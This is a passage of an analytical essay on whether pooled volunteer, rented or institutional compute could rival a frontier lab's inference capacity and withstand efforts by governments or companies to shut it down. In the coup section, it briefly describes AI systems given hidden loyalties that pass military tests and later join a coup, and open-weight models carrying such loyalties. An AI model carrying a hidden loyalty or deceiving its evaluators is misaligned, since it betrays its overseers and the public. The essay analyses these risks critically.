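| All gaming PCs | 200 million | 20 million | About 10 million H100e, at 0.05 each | Usually under 10 billion parameters |
| Cards with 24 GB or more | 8 million | 2.4 million | About 1.1 million H100e, at 0.14 each | About 27 billion parameters |

On paper, the world's gaming PCs have as much memory as 20 million H100s, but most of it is spread across different homes in pieces of about 8 GB. The cards that can run a reasonably good model together have about two-thirds of the arithmetic capacity OpenAI was using.

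Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, has made the much bolder claim that the PCs and consoles of people who play its game Fortnite represent up to 30 gigawatts (GW) of computing, according to Zuhair's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*. The game has 110 to 120 million monthly players, so that is roughly 260 watts each. This is plausible for a gaming machine under load, but Zuhair notes that the total covers the whole player base, who never all play at once. All the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the two amounts of power may be similar. But similar power doesn't mean similar output, because a data-centre rack produces several times as many tokens per watt as a desktop machine, and many of the players' machines can't hold a useful model.

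### Calculating a pool's output

A pool's output in tokens per second is

*N* × *a* × *t* ÷ *r*,

where *N* is the number of machines, *a* the share available at any moment, *t* the tokens each machine generates per second, and *r* the number of times the pool does each piece of work on average, including checks. If every request runs on two machines, *r* is 2. If audits add 1% to the work, *r* is 1.01. The formula gives the most a pool could produce, because it assumes enough requests to keep every available machine busy. All the cases below use prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000.

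The lab in this comparison has as much compute as OpenAI, 1.743 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about equally between inference and research in 2025, so inference gets 871,500 H100e. A rack of 72 GB200 chips counts as about 182 H100e, so this equals about 4,800 racks. Running Kimi K2.6 at the measured 72,000 output tokens a second per rack, they would produce about 345 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's higher estimate of a rack's output would raise that to 1.9 billion.

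**Volunteers with gaming cards.** Suppose a project attracts 280,000 cards, as Folding@home did, and that each has 24 GB and performs like an RTX 3090. With ten users sharing a card, each request for Qwen3.8 27B takes about five seconds of arithmetic, mainly for the prompt. It also takes about five seconds of reading weights, after the losses Epoch AI found in data-centre chips. If the card does these one after the other, it produces about 100 tokens a second. If 60% of the cards are available and checks add 5%, the pool produces

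280,000 × 0.6 × 100 ÷ 1.05 = 16 million tokens a second.

Qwen3.8 27B has fewer active parameters than Kimi K2.6, so the lab would get at least as many tokens from its racks with Qwen. If both the lab and the volunteers ran Qwen, the volunteers would therefore produce less than 5% of the lab's output.

The 280,000 cards would do much worse running Kimi K2.6. A 24 GB card can hold only two of the model's layers, so each copy needs a chain of 31 cards. A 100-megabit connection limits each chain to about 97 output tokens a second, because it must also carry the intermediate results for the long prompts. If new cards always replace those that leave, the pool would produce about half a million tokens a second.

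Suppose one million people each pay $20 a month into a coalition that rents GPUs, giving it $240 million a year. At the early December 2026 spot price of $8.92 an hour, it could rent about 3,070 B200s, or 384 servers with eight chips each. A B200 server can produce roughly 3,300 output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6. With 95% of the servers available and 1% used for audits, the coalition would get 1.2 million tokens a second, or about 100,000 output tokens a day for each member. To match the lab, it would need 880,000 B200s. Renting them at this price would cost about $69 billion a year, more than the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026, and the coalition would struggle to find that many.

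**An alliance of universities, states and mid-sized data centres.** The alliance has the 160,000 H100e estimated above, in 20,000 servers with eight H100s each. Every server holds a full copy of Kimi K2.6, and members lend their machines half the time. The newest chips produce about twenty times as many tokens as an H100, so a server produces only about 400 tokens a second. With 1% used for audits, the alliance produces about 4 million tokens a second.

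| Case | Machines | Available | Tokens per second each | Repetition | Total tokens per second | Share of the lab's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, Qwen3.8 27B | 280,000 cards | 60% | 100 | 1.05 | 16 million | Under 5% with the same model |
| Volunteers, Kimi K2.6 | 9,000 chains of 31 cards | 60% | 97 | 1.05 | 0.5 million | 0.15% |
| Rental coalition, Kimi K2.6 | 384 servers | 95% | 3,300 | 1.01 | 1.2 million | 0.35% |
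| Alliance, Kimi K2.6 | 20,000 servers | 50% | 400 | 1.01 | 4 million | 1.1% |
| Lab, Kimi K2.6 | 4,800 racks | 100% | 72,000 | 1 | 345 million | 100% |

The alliance has about 9% of the lab's total arithmetic capacity but would produce only about 1% of the lab's tokens. The lab could pause its research in an emergency and use all its chips for inference, which would halve every percentage in the table.

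At 4 million tokens a second, the alliance could supply about 340,000 people who use AI as heavily as Meta's employees do. Epoch AI estimates that a Meta employee uses about a million output tokens a day. Google's services, by comparison, generate perhaps 130 million output tokens a second, if their requests have the same ratio of prompt to answer as these examples.

### Which assumptions matter most

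The alliance's result depends on several uncertain numbers. The next table shows how the result changes when each number is varied alone, and then when the two with the largest effect are varied together.

| Change to the alliance | Tokens per second | Share of the lab's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | 1.1% |
| Every request runs twice | 2 million | 0.6% |
| Members lend their machines all the time | 8 million | 2.3% |
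| The 160,000 H100e are in GB200 racks | 31 million | 9% |
| All 3.2 million H100e join | 79 million | 23% |
| All 3.2 million H100e join, in GB200 racks | 627 million | 182% |

The number of owners who join matters most, followed by the age of their chips. Checking results matters much less, since even running everything twice would only halve a pool's output, while a pool of H100s produces almost nine-tenths less than the same H100e in new racks could. An alliance that can afford new hardware would probably gain more from buying it than from persuading a few more owners of old servers to join.

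With racks as good as the lab's, the alliance would need 871,500 H100e running full time to match OpenAI's inference, or 27% of the 3.2 million. This is physically possible, but it would require many companies to give up the work their chips do now. If each of the five labs used half its compute for inference, matching all of them would take about 3.1 million H100e, nearly all of the hardware.

The lab's output is also uncertain, because OpenAI still had some older chips at the end of 2025. If Hopper chips made up a third of its capacity, its estimated output would fall to about 245 million tokens a second, and the original alliance's share would rise to 1.6%.

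The number who join matters even more for the volunteers. If all 8 million owners of suitable cards took part, they would produce about 457 million tokens a second with Qwen3.8 27B, more than the lab produces with Kimi K2.6. If 5% to 10% took part, they would produce 23 to 46 million. Recruiting more owners would increase output far more than any plausible improvement in scheduling or checking.

The choice of model and the speed promised to users can also change output several times over. SemiAnalysis measured 255 output tokens a second from a B200 running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, when each user received 75 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second per user, the B200 produced only 117. The newer B300's output fell from 247 to 193 with the same change in speed. So the rental coalition could lose more than half its output by promising answers a third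 faster, while a lab with newer chips would lose about a fifth. At the higher speed, a B200 running the much smaller MiniMax M3 produced 685 tokens a second, almost six times as many as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A pool that used the smaller model whenever it was good enough could save capacity for harder requests.

### Two outside checks

The largest active network in Epoch AI's study of decentralised training was Covenant AI's Templar, which ran at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A leading AI data centre could reach about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, more than three hundred times as much. Folding@home's published peak was less than three times Templar's speed, so on this measure one data centre would still be about 120 times as fast as a pool that repeated the 2020 surge. Home graphics cards have improved since 2020, particularly at low precision. The 280,000 cards in the volunteer case would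 have about 13% of the arithmetic capacity of a data centre with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, but that assumes every volunteer has an unusually good card.

Bitcoin suggests that payment could attract far more hardware than in any of the three cases above. The same study values the equipment that secures the currency at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about half of it for inference, so a pool with Bitcoin's hardware budget could have matched OpenAI's inference capacity that year.

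Bitcoin's rewards pay for specialised machines that can't run AI models. An AI pool would need a similarly dependable source of money to get owners to buy chips that can, and that funding would have to keep growing. Some forecasts that Epoch AI cites put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, so a budget that was large enough in 2025 would be too small by then.

### Is the gap widening?

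Independent owners have far more AI hardware than they used to, but a smaller share of the total. The share held outside the five largest owners fell from 37% in early 2024 to 29% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the hardware outside those five companies grew roughly sixfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

The leading labs have grown even faster. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If both growth rates continued, their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

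If the lab's capacity quadrupled in a year and the alliance bought nothing, the alliance's output would fall from 1.1% to 0.3% of the lab's. New members could make up for this, but the alliance would have to recruit a growing share of the available chips. If the number of available chips triples each year while the lab's capacity quadruples, an alliance that starts with 10% of those chips needs 13% after one year and 42% after five to maintain its output relative to the lab's.

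According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of AI chips for Google in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spent in a little over two days what the rental coalition's million members would raise in a year.

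Growth at this pace may not last. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, though they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers. The largest owners were also on course to spend more on equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, their fleets can't grow much faster than the total. Slower growth would give a pool more time to recruit, but it wouldn't reverse the labs' existing lead.

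A pool's output can grow each year even if its share of the world's capacity shrinks. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model like Kimi K2.6 to grow 3.4-fold a year, though demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a pool with 1% of those chips could run about 19 million.

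## Would a pool keep working if a powerful actor tried to stop it?

A pool with 1% of a frontier lab's output could still matter if it kept running after a company or government had cut off everyone else's access to advanced AI. The most serious case for wanting such a pool comes from the research organisation Forethought, whose *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

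### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Anyone who stages a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Forethought describes how AI could remove this check. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty that pass the military's tests and later join a coup. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

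A pool could help mainly with the danger of exclusive access to powerful AI. If everyone had such AI, rivals could keep each other in check. Forethought expects access to narrow, because rising costs will leave fewer developers and companies will withhold their most dangerous models. Its argument concerns AI far more capable than that of April 2025 and relies more on scenarios than on evidence. The danger is smaller while several labs have similar models, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do now, but Forethought still considers it serious.

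How widely to share access depends on the capability. The last column of the table adds what a pool could contribute.

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought | What a pool could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public if possible, otherwise auditors, all political parties, foreign governments and others | Open-weight models for people who have lost commercial access |
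| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems | Searches for flaws in members' own software |
| AI research | The lab's employees and outside auditors | Little, because auditors need the lab's weights, code and training data |
| Weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | Nothing |

Forethought also warns that sharing a model may not be enough if the compute needed to get the best results from it stays concentrated. A pool would supply some of that compute, but it would not have the best model. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models, and Forethought thinks a delay of months could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up its own development.

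An open-weight model could also have a hidden loyalty, and every node running it would have the same problem. A pool should therefore keep models from several developers. Even then, the pool could only advise people who opposed a coup, and couldn't stop armed robots.

### Who can stop what

An opponent doesn't have to find every machine in a pool. It can put pressure on the companies and people the pool depends on.

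| What the pool needs | Who controls it | What a backup costs |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chip makers and the governments that license exports | Spares bought in advance, so 10% more chips for a 10% reserve |
| Cloud contracts | The cloud company and its government | About $290,000 a year to keep eight H100s idle with another company |
| Internet access | Telecom companies and the governments that license them | A second connection, and a full copy of the model at each site |
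| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | A generator, or about 240 kilowatt-hours of batteries per day for a server with eight H100s |
| A coordinator | Its operator, hosting company and domain registrar | Standby coordinators under independent managers in other countries |
| Software updates | Whoever holds the key that signs them | Several keyholders, and slower security fixes |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and crypto exchanges | A reserve, such as $60 million for three months of the rental coalition's spending |
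| Members' cooperation | Courts and governments where the members are | Enough spare capacity to replace the largest country's share |

The cloud figure uses Vast.ai's median H100 price from May 2026, and the electricity figure assumes that the server draws 10 kilowatts. In the last row, a pool with 20% of its capacity in one country needs 25% more capacity to maintain its output without that country, and a pool with half its capacity there needs 100% more.

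Home machines are harder to cut off from electricity than a large data centre. A utility can disconnect a data centre without affecting anyone else, but a gaming PC uses about as much power as a small heater, so a utility can't easily single it out. Cutting power to a whole district would also cut off the opponent's supporters.

### Chips and cloud contracts

A ban on chip sales wouldn't stop a pool immediately. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency told genuine data-centre operators that they didn't have to stop using chips they already had (BIS, 2026). But the pool would gradually fall behind as other owners bought newer chips.

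The rule that BIS (2026) announced on 15 November goes further and is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by using data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

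BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or four GB200 racks.

Spreading the chips over many sites doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS counts data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An alliance of universities that sent each request to whichever member had room might well meet that definition. If it had 160,000 H100e, it would reach the threshold once Chinese companies used half a percent of its capacity.

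The rule also affects chips that owners already have. Data centres that were above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can influence how owners use their current chips by threatening to restrict their future purchases. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, and the public can comment until 19 January.

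Some export rules favour large American companies. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian university that wanted to add a server to a pool would therefore need a licence, while an American cloud company building next door might not. A government could restrict a pool with a similar rule, though this one isn't aimed at pools.

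In the same rule, BIS formally removed a January 2025 control on AI model weights that it had already decided not to enforce. American policy now relies more clearly on controlling hardware.

Cloud companies can also tell governments who is using their chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters selling H200s to Chinese customers have to describe how the buyer checks its own customers and list the intended remote users in China and several other countries. With similar records, a government could find a pool's rental accounts and order the cloud company to close them.

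A company may cut off a customer without such an order. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to it, although no court had ordered them to. Supporters kept the documents online by copying them to hundreds of other servers. People could keep a model's weights available in the same way, but they would still need chips to run it.

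### Internet shutdowns

Governments often order telecom companies to disconnect people. The digital-rights group Access Now counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, including blocks on particular platforms (*When repression meets resistance*, 2026). Seventy-five of them continued into 2026. Myanmar had the most, with 95, but India, a democracy, had 65. Tanzania's government cut off the internet for five days around its October election.

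The longest national internet blackout began in Iran after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026. It lasted 88 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026). Iranians' access to the global internet stayed at about 1% of its pre-war level, while a slow domestic network carried basic services and state-controlled news, the Australian broadcaster SBS (2026) reported. When the government began to restore access on 26 May, the internet company Cloudflare (2026) measured traffic at only 40% of the year's previous peak.

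Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes a "class-based internet", in which the Iranian government let people who passed identity and ideological checks keep reaching the outside world. A shutdown does less harm to a government that can exempt its supporters, so the government can maintain it for longer.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 nodes, 50 of them in a country that shuts down the internet. The pool would lose 5% of its capacity and work almost as well as before, but users in that country would lose access to the other 95%. Since a coup usually takes place in one country, the pool could survive while the people who needed it most couldn't reach it.

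To help them, the pool would need full copies of the model inside the country and a coordinator that worked over local networks. A campus with eight H100s could still produce about 400 tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, or 35 million a day, for people in the same buildings. Satellite connections might help, but governments have begun to target them too. Access Now counted 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in 2025, up from four the year before.

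An occasional connection would be enough for some work. Maria Sarungi, a Tanzanian activist, told Access Now that recordings of the killings during the election blackout left the country in small batches. An 8,000-token prompt is about 30 kilobytes, far less than a video, so a pool could process documents for people who managed to connect for a minute a day. But it couldn't run an agent for them that had to respond to events.

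### Coordinators, updates and members

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways a scattered network can still depend on a centre. One server may combine all the results, or one organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines. A peer-to-peer network avoids both by letting nodes find each other, share instructions and replace machines that fail. No training project had fully achieved this by mid-2025. Peer-to-peer operation is easier when nodes only run complete models, as Switzerland's OpenTela shows.

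Software updates can undo this independence. If every node installs updates automatically, as Darkbloom's Macs do, an opponent who steals or seizes the signing key can disable the entire pool with one update. The pool could require signatures from three of five developers in different countries, but then three of them would have to sign even an urgent security fix.

An opponent with exclusive access to advanced hacking tools wouldn't need the key. Forethought worries that such an opponent could find many flaws at once and take control of military systems that share them. Home PCs are much easier targets than military systems, and nodes that run the same program share its flaws. Using several programs would reduce this risk but make audits harder.

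A pool can audit its members more easily if it knows who they are, but a government can then find and threaten them. A government could send legal orders to fifty universities in one afternoon, and most would obey. It would struggle to find 50,000 anonymous owners, but a pool that admits anonymous owners may also admit an opponent posing as thousands of them. The best compromise is probably a cooperative with members in several countries, as long as no one country hosts too much of its capacity.

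### How fast could a pool form?

A node needs the model's weights before it can work. At 100 megabits a second, downloading the 500 GB of weights for Kimi K2.6 takes about 11 hours (500 GB × 8 ÷ 100 megabits a second = 40,000 seconds). A single server with a 10-gigabit connection would need three months to send copies to 20,000 machines.

Nodes can avoid this by passing pieces of the file to each other, as BitTorrent users do. Their upload speed then limits how fast the file spreads, because one home has to send every byte that another receives. Epoch AI puts typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits a second.

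| What each node needs | Size | Download at 100 megabits a second | Exchange between homes at 60 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 31 minutes |
| A share of a larger model for a 32 GB card | 32 GB | 43 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 500 GB | 11 hours | 19 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB | 31 hours | 52 hours |

These times assume that the internet works and everyone starts at once. Most of the delay would probably come from people. A university would have to decide whether it may lend its servers, administrators would have to install and test the software, and the members would have to agree on whose requests go first. That could easily take weeks. A rush of new members might then overwhelm the coordinator, as it did at Folding@home.

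A machine that already has the weights on a drive that reads 5 GB a second can load Kimi K2.6 in under two minutes. Preparation therefore matters more than willingness to help, especially since a government may cut off the internet before new volunteers can download anything. A cooperative that expects trouble should store the weights and software at every site, get its members' legal approval in advance, and practise running the pool once or twice a year with the coordinator switched off.

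### Many small failures or one large one

A pool constantly loses machines, but its total output stays steady if they fail independently. If 1,000 machines each hold a full copy of the model and are available 60% of the time, between about 570 and 630 will be running 95% of the time. A data centre with 99.9% uptime is out of service for less than nine hours a year and wastes much less hardware. However, its owner or a government can cut off all its users at once, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5.

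Splitting each copy of a model across countries makes the pool much more fragile. Suppose each copy of Kimi K2.6 runs on a chain of twenty home cards, drawn at random from a pool spread equally across five countries. If one country disconnects, a chain has a 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%, chance of having no cards there. Losing a fifth of the cards would therefore break about 99% of the chains until the coordinator rebuilt them. If each chain stayed within one country, only a fifth would break.

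Nodes can also fail together. A bad update could stop them all, and in a crisis many owners would want their machines for themselves. If availability fell from 60% to 30%, the pool would lose half its output.

Large companies also have several data centres, backup generators, lawyers and security staff, so they are probably better protected than a pool against criminals, power cuts and most hostile governments. A pool's advantage is greatest when the danger comes from the company itself or from a government the company has to obey.

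### Aggressors, criminals and regulators

A pool that an illegitimate ruler can't stop would also be hard for a legitimate regulator to stop. Kryś and colleagues point out that most of the chips needed to run open-weight models at scale are in data centres, where governments can intervene if a model turns out to be dangerous. A true peer-to-peer network would have no obvious off switch and nobody to hold responsible. Epoch AI also observes that training on dispersed machines limits what governments can regulate through large data centres.

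Dispersal also makes it easier to hide the size of a job by dividing it among several cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. They discuss training, where machines must exchange data periodically, though the machines that trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 did so only every 38 minutes. Machines that answer separate requests don't need to exchange any data, so an investigator monitoring traffic between them would find even less. Proposed thresholds based on training compute also would not cover a pool that only runs finished models, however large it grew.

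Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute regulation, think the fears about decentralized training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across many sites, and that cloud companies know who rents large amounts. The article adds that reinforcement learning may weaken this kind of oversight, because the machines need to exchange updates less often.

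The same reasoning largely applies to pools that run models. Regulators could easily find an alliance with 20,000 servers. They would have more trouble finding 280,000 gaming cards, but those cards can run only small models well. A pool strong enough to worry regulators would therefore probably be visible, which would also make it easier for an illegitimate ruler to find.

Criminals can rent chips to run a strong open-weight model, so they don't need a pool. But a pool could offer them more capacity at a lower price, perhaps with anonymity. It would be particularly useful for searching many programs for security flaws. Forethought wants defenders to get strong hacking capabilities first, but a pool open to everyone would give attackers those capabilities on the same day as defenders.

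Supporters of pools can reply that members can set rules, verify users and keep logs. Forethought recommends similar measures to AI companies, including logs that several parties review, because some misuse is noticeable only across many sessions. These measures could work reasonably well in a cooperative of institutions that each take responsibility for their own users.

In a more open pool, each node sees only a few of a user's prompts, so someone would have to collect the logs in one place to find a pattern. Collecting them would destroy much of the privacy that dispersal provides, and a government that seized the logs could learn who had been organising against it. The pool could delete prompts after a month and encrypt the logs so that three of five members in different countries had to agree to open them. Those precautions would slow urgent investigations and erase evidence of plots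 that took more than a month to prepare.

The rules also apply only to the pool's own machines. An expelled user keeps the weights, and can rent chips elsewhere or start another pool that keeps no logs. Even members who want to enforce the rules may not agree on who is breaking them. During a coup, each side would accuse the other of seizing power illegally, and the members would have to decide whose access to cut off while one side was threatening to arrest them.
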